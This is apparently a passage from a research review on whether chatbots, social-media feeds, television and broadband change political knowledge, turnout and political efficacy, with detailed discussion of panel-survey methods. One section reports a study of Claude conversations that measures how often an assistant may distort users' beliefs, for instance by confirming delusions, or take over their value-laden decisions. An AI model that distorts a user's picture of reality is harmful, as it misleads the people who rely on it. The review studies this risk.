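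Other voting tools have also increased knowledge. Macdonald (2026) reports on three experiments by Semra Sevi and her colleagues, in which nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 with no party affiliation could discuss their priorities with a chatbot. Their knowledge of where the parties stood rose by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and by 4 points on others. The chatbot had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote.

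### Whether chatbots affect turnout

Evidence on turnout is limited. *A nonpartisan source grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which people who used an AI voter guide reported stronger intentions to vote. However, intentions can be a poor predictor of turnout, as the negative campaigning studies showed.

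Ash and colleagues asked people after the election whether they had voted. The BallotBot group was 0.7 percentage points less likely to report voting on the assigned measure and 2.3 points less likely to report voting for president, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Judging by the standard errors, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 5 or 6 points. More than a third of participants had dropped out by then. In the voter-guide group, 93% said they had voted for president, which left little room for an increase.

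Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed British adults just after the 2024 general election. Among those who had used chatbots for political information, 60% said it had not influenced whether they intended to vote, about 32% said it had encouraged them to vote, and about 8% said it had discouraged them. But people are poor judges of what caused their own behaviour, and the survey has no comparison group.

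Hoffmann, at the University of Bamberg, studies the same question in *Hey ChatGPT, Should I Vote or Abstain?*, using a January 2026 survey of 1,200 people in Germany. Hoffmann argues in the abstract that chatbots could raise turnout by making information about parties and voting procedures easier to get, but gives no estimate there. Even a strong association between chatbot use and turnout would be hard to interpret, since people who ask a chatbot about an election may already have intended to vote.

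### Five days of personal advice

Trials that repeat conversations over several days can show how people's relationship with an assistant develops. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, a second group's had a user profile based on a survey, and a third group's had no personal information.

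Repeated use had more effect than personalisation. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, found it more useful and became more willing to take its advice. Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed general self-efficacy, which is people's confidence that they can handle whatever happens in their lives. For the chatbot with memory, the estimated effect was −0.09 SD (95% confidence interval about −0.24 to +0.06), measured against the variation that remained after accounting for earlier scores, so a modest fall is still possible.

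Akbulut and colleagues also report that people in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. This fits the worry that assistants displace human contact, as does the AI deactivation trial's finding that people who stopped using assistants turned to others more. But every group talked to a chatbot, so we don't know how much comfort would have changed over the five days without one. The sessions were about friends and family, and people might respond differently to advice about a planning objection.

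### The missing estimate of political efficacy

No published randomised study appears to estimate how weeks or months of using an AI assistant change political efficacy. Hackenburg and colleagues studied something related, since one of their strategies concerned the impact of signing a petition. They asked participants how strongly they had experienced the feeling or belief that each strategy targeted. But they used the answers to compare strategies, and believing that a particular petition may succeed is different from believing that one can influence politics.

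The closest result comes from an experiment in Beijing. Liu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Government Chatbots With and Without Deployed Generative AI Influence Institutionalized Political Participation*, showed people scenarios in which a government service chatbot either did or did not use generative AI. Generative AI made people more willing to participate through official channels but lowered their political efficacy. The researchers also conclude that this drop in efficacy itself made people more willing to participate.

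The first two results resemble those of some studies of attack ads, where intention to vote rose while efficacy fell. The evidence for the third is weaker, because the researchers varied the chatbot but not efficacy, so something else about the scenario could explain the link. The abstract gives no effect sizes. People may also react differently to a described chatbot than to one they use, and results from official channels in China may not apply to countries with competitive elections.

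Knowing that AI is involved can affect people's willingness to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans about public discussions in which AI would help to process information or moderate. They found that people were less willing to join such discussions, and they call this an "AI penalty". Respondents were reacting to a description, and the effect might weaken with experience.

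In *The Power of Conversation* (Balogh, Greene and Luxton, 2026), people ask an AI about the European Parliament. The trial varies whether they can ask follow-up questions and whether the AI sounds friendly or neutral. The outcomes include efficacy and trust in institutions, but the abstract contains no results. The trial should show whether a conversational style changes efficacy in the short term. It cannot show how using an AI assistant compares with not using one, because every version uses AI.

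Eke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, have registered a trial that does include a group without a study chatbot. They planned to recruit about 3,000 university students in Benin and encourage two-thirds of them to use an AI chatbot on WhatsApp for about six weeks around the presidential election of April 2026. The researchers cover the cost, which matters because only 32% of people in Benin have internet access. Introducing a chatbot to people who may have used AI very little avoids the main weakness of deactivation trials. The main outcomes include political knowledge, turnout, trust in institutions and satisfaction with democracy, but the registration does not list political efficacy.

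## Panel surveys and records of real AI conversations

Experiments on feeds and assistants have mostly lasted weeks or months, and few have measured political efficacy. Surveys can follow people for years, and AI companies hold records of millions of conversations. But the people in these data chose for themselves whether to use feeds or assistants, so it is much harder to tell what caused what.

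### What one-time surveys find

In one-time surveys, heavy users of feeds report more political efficacy than other people. *Feeling Informed and Feeling Heard*, by Wan and colleagues, surveyed a representative sample of 2,930 Dutch adults about seven digital platforms. Frequent users of recommender systems had higher internal and external efficacy. The link with external efficacy was mediated by users' impression that what they saw matched their own opinions. Seeing posts they agree with may well make users feel that people like them have a voice, but it gives them no evidence of whether officials listen.

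Maese and Jones report a similar pattern in a survey of more than 20,000 American adults by Gallup and the Charles F. Kettering Foundation. The relative gap between heavy social media users and non-users was even wider for external efficacy than for belief in citizens' power. Among heavy users, 31% thought the government was responsive to the interests of people like them, compared with 15% of non-users. Heavy users also had more confidence in protests, donations and town halls. But they were less likely to call democracy the best form of government (57% compared with 72%) and more willing to accept violence for a political goal.

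Careless answers could explain part of this pattern. People who click at random raise agreement with unpopular statements and lower agreement with popular ones, which is roughly how heavy users differed from non-users. But if a random answer is equally likely to be yes or no, nearly half of the heavy users would have to be answering at random to explain the whole gap in perceived responsiveness, so most of the gap is probably real.

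Even a real gap in efficacy does not show that social media raised it, because confident people may seek out more politics. *How Political Efficacy Relates to Algorithmic Selection* (Bruns, 2026) describes a conference talk by Wan on Google Discover, a feed that an algorithm selects entirely. About 190 people donated data on some 70,000 links they had opened. Those with higher internal or external efficacy were more likely to click on political items. Because feeds adapt to clicks, a confident user could end up with a more political feed even if the feed did not make her confident.

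Some non-users may be former users. If someone deleted her accounts because she found social media discouraging, her low efficacy now widens the gap between users and non-users. If the feed caused her discouragement, the harm it did would make social media look better in the survey. Gallup adjusted for age, income and other factors, but such adjustments cannot correct for people leaving for this reason.

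The same problem affects surveys of AI assistants. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* reports on a survey of 1,461 German internet users just before the 2024 European elections. Few used generative AI for political information, and those who did so more often were already more interested in politics, trusted the news more and followed more of it. A simple comparison of users and non-users would therefore probably make the assistant's effects look better than they are.

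### Following the same people

Panel studies can separate differences between people from changes within them. Suppose Ana spends three hours a day on feeds and has an efficacy score of 4 out of 5, while Ben spends one hour and scores 2. A single survey would suggest that each extra hour goes with one more point of efficacy. A year later, both spend an hour more a day and score 0.2 points lower. Ana still uses feeds more and has higher efficacy than Ben, but each person's efficacy fell as their use rose.

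For decades the standard way to analyse such data has been the cross-lagged panel model. It predicts each person's efficacy from her own efficacy and feed use at the previous interview:

efficacy₂ = *a* × efficacy₁ + *b* × use₁ + error.

A matching equation predicts later feed use from earlier efficacy. Researchers interpret *b* as the effect of feed use on efficacy and compare it with the effect of efficacy on feed use.

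*b* mixes within-person and between-person effects. Matthes, Nanz and colleagues note in *Disentangling the longitudinal relationship between social media use* that researchers commonly use and recommend this model despite this problem. Controlling for one earlier score is not enough to fix it, because a single score is an imperfect measure of someone's usual level.

A made-up case shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose feed use has no effect on efficacy at all. Stable differences between people account for 60% of the variation in each, those stable levels correlate at 0.5, and everything else is passing fluctuation. Efficacy scores from two interviews then correlate at 0.6, while use and efficacy correlate at 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, whether researchers measure them at the same interview or at different ones. The model's estimate of *b* is

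(0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.13.

The researcher would conclude that each extra SD of use raises later efficacy by 0.13 SD. This estimate is about three times the pooled effect of negative campaigning, and it is due entirely to differences in who uses feeds.

The random-intercept version of the model removes this error by splitting each score into three parts: the average for everyone at that interview, the person's usual level (her random intercept) and her deviation from it. Only the deviations enter the lagged equations, so the model tests whether someone who uses feeds more than usual at one interview has less efficacy than usual at a later one. In the made-up case, the estimated effect would correctly be zero, apart from chance. The model needs at least three interviews, because with two it can't distinguish a usual level from a deviation that happens to last.

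### Why the newer model has not settled the matter

Many researchers now use the random-intercept version of the cross-lagged panel model, including Zarouali and Schreurs (2026) in *From informed to overwhelmed*, which cites Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman's 2015 critique of the older model. Defenders of the older model reply that the two models answer different questions. For example, whether heavy users end up with less efficacy than light users is a question about differences between people, which the newer model sets aside.

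This objection matters a great deal for slow effects. After five years of the imaginary feed described earlier, heavy users' efficacy would be 0.095 SD lower than it would otherwise have been. If a panel survey then interviewed them three times in one autumn, their use and efficacy would both be close to their new usual levels. The model would count the whole loss as a stable difference between people and show no within-person effect.

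The older model cannot distinguish heavy users who lost their efficacy through the feed from those who never had it, so going back to it would not help. The newer model is better at avoiding false effects, but people whose feed use never changes contribute almost nothing to its estimate, and a null result from a short panel rules out only effects that quickly follow a change in use.

Neither model accounts for causes that change over time. When the council cuts a bus route, a passenger may spend more time in local Facebook groups and lose faith in the council in the same month. Her deviations would correlate just as they would if using Facebook had made her lose faith.

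### Intervals, dropout and repeated questions

The result also depends on how long researchers wait between interviews. Suppose that use 1 SD above someone's usual level lowers her efficacy by 0.01 SD in the next month, that 80% of any unusual use carries over from month to month, and that 95% of any change in efficacy survives. The lagged effect over *k* months is then

0.01 × (0.95^k − 0.8^k) / (0.95 − 0.8).

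| Months between interviews | Fall in efficacy (SD) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.023 |
| 9 | 0.033 |
| 24 | 0.019 |

At first the effect grows, because the extra use continues and its effects add up. Later it shrinks as people return to their usual habits and efficacy recovers. Two flawless studies of the same feed could therefore report effects that differ by a factor of three if they measure at different times. Election panels usually conduct all their interviews within a single campaign, which works much better for measuring fast effects than slow ones.

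Panels lose more participants when the interval between surveys is longer. *I Feel Informed?* surveyed 2,058 South Korean internet users in 2022 and 1,264 of them again in 2023, a loss of 39%. The study found that people who came across more news on social media felt better informed but did no better on a quiz. Losing that many participants could bias a panel on civic agency, because people who have given up on politics are likely to give up on surveys about politics too.

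If 100 people in a panel of 1,000 lose a full SD of efficacy and everyone else stays the same, the average fall is 0.10 SD. If half of those 100 drop out but only a fifth of the others do, the remaining 770 people show an average fall of 0.065 SD. Weighting by age, education or first-year efficacy would not correct this underestimate if the people who left looked the same on those measures at the start as those who stayed.

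Repeated questioning can change the people who stay in a panel. A woman who expects another survey in the spring may start to notice who runs the buses, and her internal efficacy may rise because of the study. If the questions affect everyone equally, researchers can still compare heavier and lighter users, but the overall trend is unreliable. They can check for this effect by recruiting new people in later rounds and comparing them with similar people who have answered before.

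### What panels on efficacy have found

In the panel closest to the question, Nanz and Matthes (2025, *Feeling informed or being informed about politics?*) interviewed 686 people three times during Germany's 2021 national election campaign. They asked about incidental exposure, or coming across political information while doing something else online, and distinguished people who only scanned it from those who read it properly. They used the random-intercept model.

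Neither scanning nor properly reading what they came across raised people's internal efficacy over time. Proper reading increased their political knowledge between the second and third interviews, but not between the first and second. Scanning had no within-person link with knowledge. Compared with other people, those who often read what they came across had higher internal efficacy but did not know more about politics.

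This is a good reason to distrust the positive association in the Dutch survey as evidence of an effect, but it is weaker evidence that feeds have no effect on efficacy. The abstract reports no coefficients or intervals, but the sample size gives a rough idea of the precision. A simple correlation among 686 people has a standard error of about 0.038, so the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it were about 0.11 or larger. A within-person estimate from three interviews is unlikely to be much more precise. The interviews also covered only one campaign, and the study did not measure external efficacy, which seems more easily affected by passing events.

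Other political outcomes show a similar pattern. Zarouali and Schreurs interviewed people three times during an election campaign to study microtargeting, the tailoring of campaign ads to particular voters. People who saw more of these ads than others were considerably more interested and engaged in politics, but the researchers found no significant association between a person seeing more ads than usual and being more interested or engaged than usual. They point out that these within-person estimates leaned negative, as one would expect if a sudden surge of ads put people off, but the estimates are weak evidence because chance could easily have produced them.

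The broadest evidence is Nanz and Matthes's meta-analysis, *Democratic consequences of incidental exposure to political information*, which covers 106 samples and more than 100,000 respondents. In one-time surveys, people with more incidental exposure followed more news, knew more about politics, discussed it more and participated in it more. In panel studies, these associations were substantially smaller but still significant. Exposure therefore probably does not cause most of the association found in one-time surveys, although it may cause some of it. Efficacy was not one of the five outcomes studied.

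No published panel seems to have tracked political efficacy among users of AI assistants. The closest study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* in *Psychological Science*, measured loneliness in more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who increased their use of social chatbots later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict any loss of connection.

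The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Like the AI deactivation trial, the study gives some support to the idea that assistants displace human contact. It also shows that a panel survey on efficacy could easily mislead if it relied on a single question.

### How often people bring politics to an assistant

Conversation records preserve what people typed, so they don't depend on memory the way survey answers about media use do. AI companies and outside researchers have measured the political share of these records several times, with results ranging from 0.5% to 10%.

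Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week before the November elections. It counted any conversation that touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the figures for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data Anthropic had released for April and May, and counted only conversations whose main subject was politics or public records.

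| Source | Conversations | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zu | Public datasets, 2023 to 2025 | Politics, including dealings with agencies | 3.9% |
| Free Systems | Claude, US, spring 2026 | Main subject is politics or public records | About 0.5% |
| Anthropic, October | Claude, US, one week | Touches on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic, October | Claude, US, one week | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
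| Anthropic, December | Claude, US, Election Day | Touches on politics | About 10% |
| Anthropic, December | Claude, US, Election Day | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

Most of the spread comes from differences in definitions and dates. Zu and Anthropic count a question about a housing benefit as political, though its main subject may not be politics. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity was under 0.5% of use for most of the year and just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. Those figures also include businesses using Claude through their own software, so they are an imperfect baseline for 2026.

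A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of citizens. If someone has 200 conversations a month and asks about her ballot in one of them, 0.5% of her conversations are about the election. The UK AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. In a May 2026 US poll of 1,892 people, reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, against 68% for news articles.

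Data on real AI conversations count against the idea that voters are already delegating their political judgement on a large scale. In Anthropic's October sample, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations, or around one in fifty of those about elections. Free Systems found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation.

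The exception, which matters for local democracy, was low-profile contests such as judicial races and ballot measures. Around Election Day, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh options or decide in these contests. People know least about these votes, and an assistant's answer competes with the fewest other sources. Many people would otherwise skip them or guess, so help with them could increase civic agency just as easily as reduce it.

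Elections seem to cause some of this demand. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that voted later. The political share of conversations rose in the states with primaries and barely moved in the others, an estimated effect of 0.1 percentage points, or about 20%. Of 210 topics, only two rose more than politics in the states with primaries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result shows that people turn to an assistant when they have something to decide, but not whether the conversations make them better able to decide.

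Events can also change how people talk. Zu compared conversations just before and just after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 presidential election. Americans did not bring politics to AI much more often, but their political messages became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme, with no comparable shift in other countries. Because the study compared conversations rather than individual people, the same users may have become more heated, or calmer users may have left while angrier ones arrived. The Ana and Ben example has the same ambiguity, but here there is no second interview to resolve it.

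### Signs of disempowerment in conversations

Sharma and colleagues made the largest attempt to find lost agency in such records. Most of their data and two of the authors come from Anthropic. They define disempowerment by whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether her judgements and actions fit her values. Transcripts rarely show those values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. This includes cases where an assistant may distort a user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, and cases where a user may hand over moral judgements, or let the assistant make value-laden decisions and write the words that carry them out.

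The researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model screened out irrelevant ones, such as routine technical work. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of potential, and on four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. For action, "severe" meant that the user outsourced many decisions across different areas of life. No researcher read the conversations.

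Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and the other two were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software development. When users delegated actions, the subject was most often a personal relationship, followed by work. Legal and regulatory matters, which are closer to civic life, were less common.

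These rates are less certain than they look. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but one level is the difference between "moderate" and "severe". Severe ratings are also so rare that if the model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Errors in the other direction would hide real cases, and the screening step had already missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

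Sharma and colleagues also looked for harm that had already happened, such as a user who sent a message the assistant had written and then regretted it. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to come back and tell the assistant.

Disempowerment potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long, so this analysis used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The rise is hard to interpret because who gives ratings, and why, may have changed. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations show disempowerment potential and 45 are complaints about basic failures. If a better model eliminates 30 of those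 complaints, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 7%, even though nobody is relying on the assistant more.

A shift towards riskier subjects explains only part of the trend, because the rates also rose within those subjects. New models came out at about the same time, but the rates rose over several months, which does not look like the effect of a single release. Users may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Sharma and colleagues think several of these causes probably contributed.

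The same ratings give some support to Oberman's assumption that people who rely on an adviser rate it more highly. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more thumbs up than average. But this compares different conversations, so it does not show that a user grows fonder of the assistant as she leans on it. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that companies use to turn human ratings into training. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering responses much, so the incentive in the ratings did not carry over strongly into that stage of training.

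### What a transcript leaves out

Someone can lose civic agency without having any conversation that Sharma and colleagues would call disempowering. For example, a woman who has an assistant draft an objection to a planning application every year for a decade may no longer be able to write one herself, even if each draft accurately states her views.

Even her reliance is ambiguous. Three people could ask an assistant for the same letter about the same bus route and leave identical transcripts, though one would otherwise have written it herself, one would never have written at all, and one closes the window without sending it. The assistant replaced the first person's effort, enabled the second's, and changed nothing for the third. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether a user came back the next week more or less capable. Transcripts also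 don't show what people do outside the conversation, such as attending a council meeting.

Other analyses of conversations look more reassuring but have the same limits. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers studied about 250,000 conversations. A Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them and usually adapted what Claude produced. It also found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. Both findings depend on Claude's answers to questions about each conversation. Anthropic warns that the categories are sensitive to how researchers word those questions, and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations.

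Interviews can capture what people do when they aren't using AI. Beacock and colleagues spoke to an American they call Travis, who was relieved to have AI's help with data analysis but worried about his mental agility. When he needed to do a simple sum, he had to stop himself from asking a chatbot and work it out in his head. Records of his AI use would include the data analysis but not the sum, which is better evidence of whether he was keeping the skill.

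Voters' own accounts tend to be positive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed people who had used AI to research their ballots, and they said it let them vote with more confidence. One Californian turned to Claude after feeling overwhelmed by a contest with 61 candidates. For someone who might otherwise have left that line blank, such help could be a real gain in civic agency. But the newspaper interviewed people who had used AI and then voted, so its story would have missed anyone who asked a chatbot about the contest and then stayed home.

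## Media rollouts and closures studied over years

Panels, conversation records and nearly all the experiments follow individual users. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) argues that such studies miss much of what people worry about. In a typical trial, one person quits a platform while almost everyone she knows keeps using it, but the public debate is about what happened when a whole society started using it. Felton writes about teenagers' mental health, but the argument applies at least as well to civic agency, which depends on what neighbours, newspapers and officials do.

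Researchers can get closer to answering the larger question by comparing places that gained or lost a medium at different times. Some of these comparisons cover decades, far longer than any trial of a feed or an AI assistant.

### Local and society-wide effects

Felton distinguishes the effect of one person quitting (a local effect) from the effect of everyone quitting (a society-wide effect). Let *Y*(*a*, *b*) be a woman's political efficacy when she does *a* and everyone else does *b*. Then

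local effect = *Y*(quits, others stay) − *Y*(stays, others stay)

society-wide effect = *Y*(quits, others quit) − *Y*(stays, others stay).

The two differ by *Y*(quits, others quit) − *Y*(quits, others stay), which is what changes for her when other people quit too. A deactivation trial cannot measure this because the others stay.

Felton compares quitting social media alone to quitting smoking in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of smokers, where the quitter still breathes her neighbours' smoke. Other people's social media use can still affect someone who has quit. Her friends may show her posts, pass on their anxiety or socialise mostly online without her. Institutions may adapt too, for instance if news outlets publish more negative stories because those spread better.

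Suppose a town's newspaper closed because its readers had moved to feeds. A woman there who leaves Facebook for a six-week trial does not get the newspaper back. If her own use had lowered her efficacy by 0.02 SD and the closure had lowered it by another 0.08 SD, the trial could find an effect of at most 0.02 SD, even though social media had lowered her efficacy by 0.10 SD in total.

The effect of some people leaving a platform and the effect of everyone leaving could even have opposite signs. People who left Facebook before the 2020 US election signed fewer online petitions, partly because their friends were still sharing petitions there. If everyone had left, campaigners would have had to collect signatures elsewhere, and the total might have fallen or risen.

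Cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole groups instead of individuals, can capture some of these effects. Felton cites one by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani (2026) as suggestive evidence that quitting has a larger effect per person when more people do it. But only about 33% of group members other than the main participants complied. *Media sosial berdampak buruk terhadap kesehatan mental* (2026), from the Indonesian polling company SMRC, appears to describe the same trial, which SMRC ran with Princeton University in 30 provincial capitals. The trial measured mental health, and its two months of fieldwork were too short to capture slower changes such as a town regaining a newspaper.

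### Television and turnout in American counties

In *Television and Voter Turnout*, Gentzkow (2006) used the uneven arrival of television in the United States to estimate its effect on voting. The government licensed commercial television in July 1941 and banned new stations less than a year later to save materials for the war. Stations spread quickly after 1945, but the regulator issued no licences between September 1948 and April 1952 because neighbouring stations were interfering with each other. Some counties therefore had television years before others, partly for reasons unrelated to their voters.

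Television also spread fast enough for its effects to show. In many areas, ownership rose from nothing to 70% of households in about five years, and households with a set watched for more than four hours a day.

Gentzkow compared changes in turnout between counties with and without television, a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing turnout levels would have been misleading because large, rich cities got television first, and turnout in the earliest group of counties had averaged 73% in 1940, compared with 55% in the latest. Suppose turnout falls from 60% to 56% in a county that gains television, and from 52% to 50% in one that still has none. The estimated effect is the first county's extra fall of 2 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if turnout would have changed equally in both counties without television.

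The reach of the signal made that assumption more plausible. Stations broadcast over a radius of roughly 100 miles, so they served farmland as well as cities. Newton County, Indiana, had no urban population and only 27 people per square mile, but it was in Chicago's television market. Gentzkow could compare places like it with rural counties that got television later because they were far from a big city. He divided the counties into thirds by each of six characteristics, including population, density and income. The estimated effect on turnout was negative in all 18 groups and statistically significant in 17.

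The timing of the decline also fits an effect of television. Until 1950, turnout in counties that had television before 1945 fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year relative to counties that got it in 1952 or later. The gap stopped widening once the later counties had television too.

The main analysis models turnout in each county and year as

turnout = county's usual level + region's shared change that year + γ × years of television + other characteristics.

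The coefficient γ is the effect of each additional year. For midterm elections it was −0.196 percentage points, or about −2 points a decade. For presidential elections it was −0.067 points, or about −0.7 points a decade, which was not statistically significant.

In his preferred model, Gentzkow estimates that television had lowered midterm turnout outside the South by 5.6 points by 1970, about half of the total decline since the 1950s. Other reasonable models gave estimates from 4.1 to 9.5 points, and he advises caution about the exact size.

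This is good evidence that a medium can slowly reduce participation by an amount that no ordinary trial would detect. If turnout is around 50%, an effect of 0.196 percentage points is 0.004 standard deviations. A trial that ended after the first year would have needed about a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### How television may have reduced voting

Gentzkow's explanation is that television displaced local political news, even though it added national news. Until 1963, the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted only 15 minutes. Local stations usually scheduled half an hour of news, and 20 minutes of that went to sport and weather. A newspaper could cover a local race for Congress in much more detail.

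Gentzkow analyzed the 1952 National Election Study, which interviewed 1,899 people when many counties still had no television. After he adjusted for differences between places and people, residents of counties with television were 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Among people who planned to vote, those in counties with television were 25 points less likely to be able to name a House candidate, but no less likely to name a candidate for the Senate or for governor.

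The estimate for House candidates is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 47 points. It also comes from a single survey, so Gentzkow could not compare changes as he did for turnout. But the pattern fits the explanation, since knowledge fell most for the contests that television covered least.

He also looked at markets with many congressional districts, where a station could give little time to any one race. Television's effect on midterm turnout was larger there, which fits the explanation, but its effect on knowledge of House candidates was not larger. The evidence that television reduced voting is therefore stronger than the evidence about how it did so.

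Campbell and his colleagues first asked their questions about political efficacy in the 1952 survey, but Gentzkow did not study it. Researchers could still compare the answers in counties with and without television. Judging by the precision of the newspaper estimate, this comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.28 SD, so it would probably miss a moderate effect.

*The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) found that public television can increase participation. It used four decades of municipal turnout data from Norway, where television spread in the 1960s and 1970s and its arrival date depended mostly on geography. Television reduced turnout in the United States, and the contrast suggests that a new medium's effect depends on its content and on what it replaces.

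### Broadband in Germany, Britain and Italy

Studies of broadband mostly rely on differences in access created by the old telephone network. *E-lections* (Falck, Gold and Heblich, 2014) explains that early German broadband (DSL) ran over existing telephone wires, and almost a third of West German municipalities could not readily get it because the signal would have been too weak. Engineers had laid out the wires for phone calls, so otherwise similar places got fast internet at different times.

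Falck and colleagues compared about 12,000 municipalities across the election cycles of 1995 to 1999 and 2004 to 2008. They found that broadband reduced turnout in West Germany, mainly in state and federal elections, but not in East Germany. Average turnout fell from 73% to 65% between the two periods, and someone looking only at national trends might have attributed the whole decline to the internet.

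The displacement differed from that in Gentzkow's study. German broadband did not seem to reduce newspaper reading, but it did reduce viewing of television, which was the main source of news about non-local politics. People with broadband also seemed to spend more time on entertainment.

An earlier study of Germany by Czernich also used distance from the telephone network to predict which places would have broadband, but its results pointed towards higher turnout. Both studies cover a period before social media mattered much in German campaigns.

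In *Internet and Politics*, Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2019) studied local elections in Britain and found that broadband displaced radio and newspapers and lowered turnout, especially among younger and less educated people. They also found suggestive evidence that councils in areas with more broadband spent less and set lower taxes.

If councils changed their policies because fewer people voted, everyone in the area would have been affected, including people who never went online. A trial that paid individuals to give up broadband would not detect this effect, because one person's vote would not change the council's budget.

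*Politics 2.0* (Campante, Durante and Sobbrio, 2018) followed Italian municipalities from 1996 to 2013 and found that broadband substantially reduced turnout in parliamentary elections until 2008. But it also encouraged other kinds of participation, including local protest groups that organised online. After 2008, when these groups joined to form the Five Star Movement, the fall in turnout largely reversed.

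A study that ended in 2008 would have reported a lasting loss of participation, and one that measured only turnout would have missed the protest groups. The reversal supports Jedlička's objection that people notice changes and organise in response. But the voters came back only because of a new party, so the same might not happen elsewhere.

### Children who grew up with entertainment television

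*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) is the study that comes closest to measuring a long-term effect on efficacy. It concerns Mediaset, the private Italian network that Silvio Berlusconi built before he entered politics. Mediaset reached about half the population with a good signal in 1985 and 98% by 1990. It broadcast almost nothing but light entertainment and films, and had no news programmes until 1991.

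Durante and colleagues measured the strength of Mediaset's 1985 signal in each municipality. They adjusted for how strong it would have been without hills in the way, so the remaining differences came largely from the terrain. They looked at election surveys from 1994 to 2013, long after nearly everyone had access to the network.

People who were under 10 in 1985 were less engaged as adults if they lived where the early signal was stronger. For each additional standard deviation of signal strength, they were 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to an association such as a union, party or cooperative. They also did worse on numeracy tests. People who were older in 1985 showed no significant change in interest or membership.

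This is the kind of cohort effect that a study of adults would miss. It also lasted a long time. If the extra exposure had ended in 1990 and its effect had halved every year, roughly as in the New Haven voting experiment, only a sixteenth would have remained by 1994. An effect of 0.2 SD in that year would then have had to start at 3.2 SD, which is implausible. Either the effect faded much more slowly or something kept renewing it, such as a lasting habit of watching more television.

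The surveys also included two statements that resemble standard efficacy questions, although Durante and colleagues treat them as signs of populist attitudes. Across all ages, people in places with a stronger early signal were 6.3 percentage points more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote, a difference of about 0.14 SD given that 70% of respondents agreed. This suggests lower external efficacy, but the statement also measures distrust of politicians. People in these places were also 2.3 points more likely to agree that politics is too complicated, which is closer to a measure of internal efficacy, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

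Turnout was no lower where Mediaset had arrived early, and in 2013 it was slightly higher.

But support for Berlusconi's party was about 1 point higher in places with a stronger early signal, and the difference lasted for five elections. People's political choices did change, so this is not a case of civic agency falling while beliefs stayed the same.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, propose that the programmes promoted particular values rather than making viewers less capable or less involved. If so, some of the apparent loss of agency could be a change in what people wanted from politics.

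The surveys recorded where people lived when researchers interviewed them, not where they had lived in 1985. Someone who grew up in a valley with no signal and later moved to Milan would count as an early viewer. If people moved for reasons unrelated to television, such errors would usually make the estimates too small.

### Gaining or losing a newspaper

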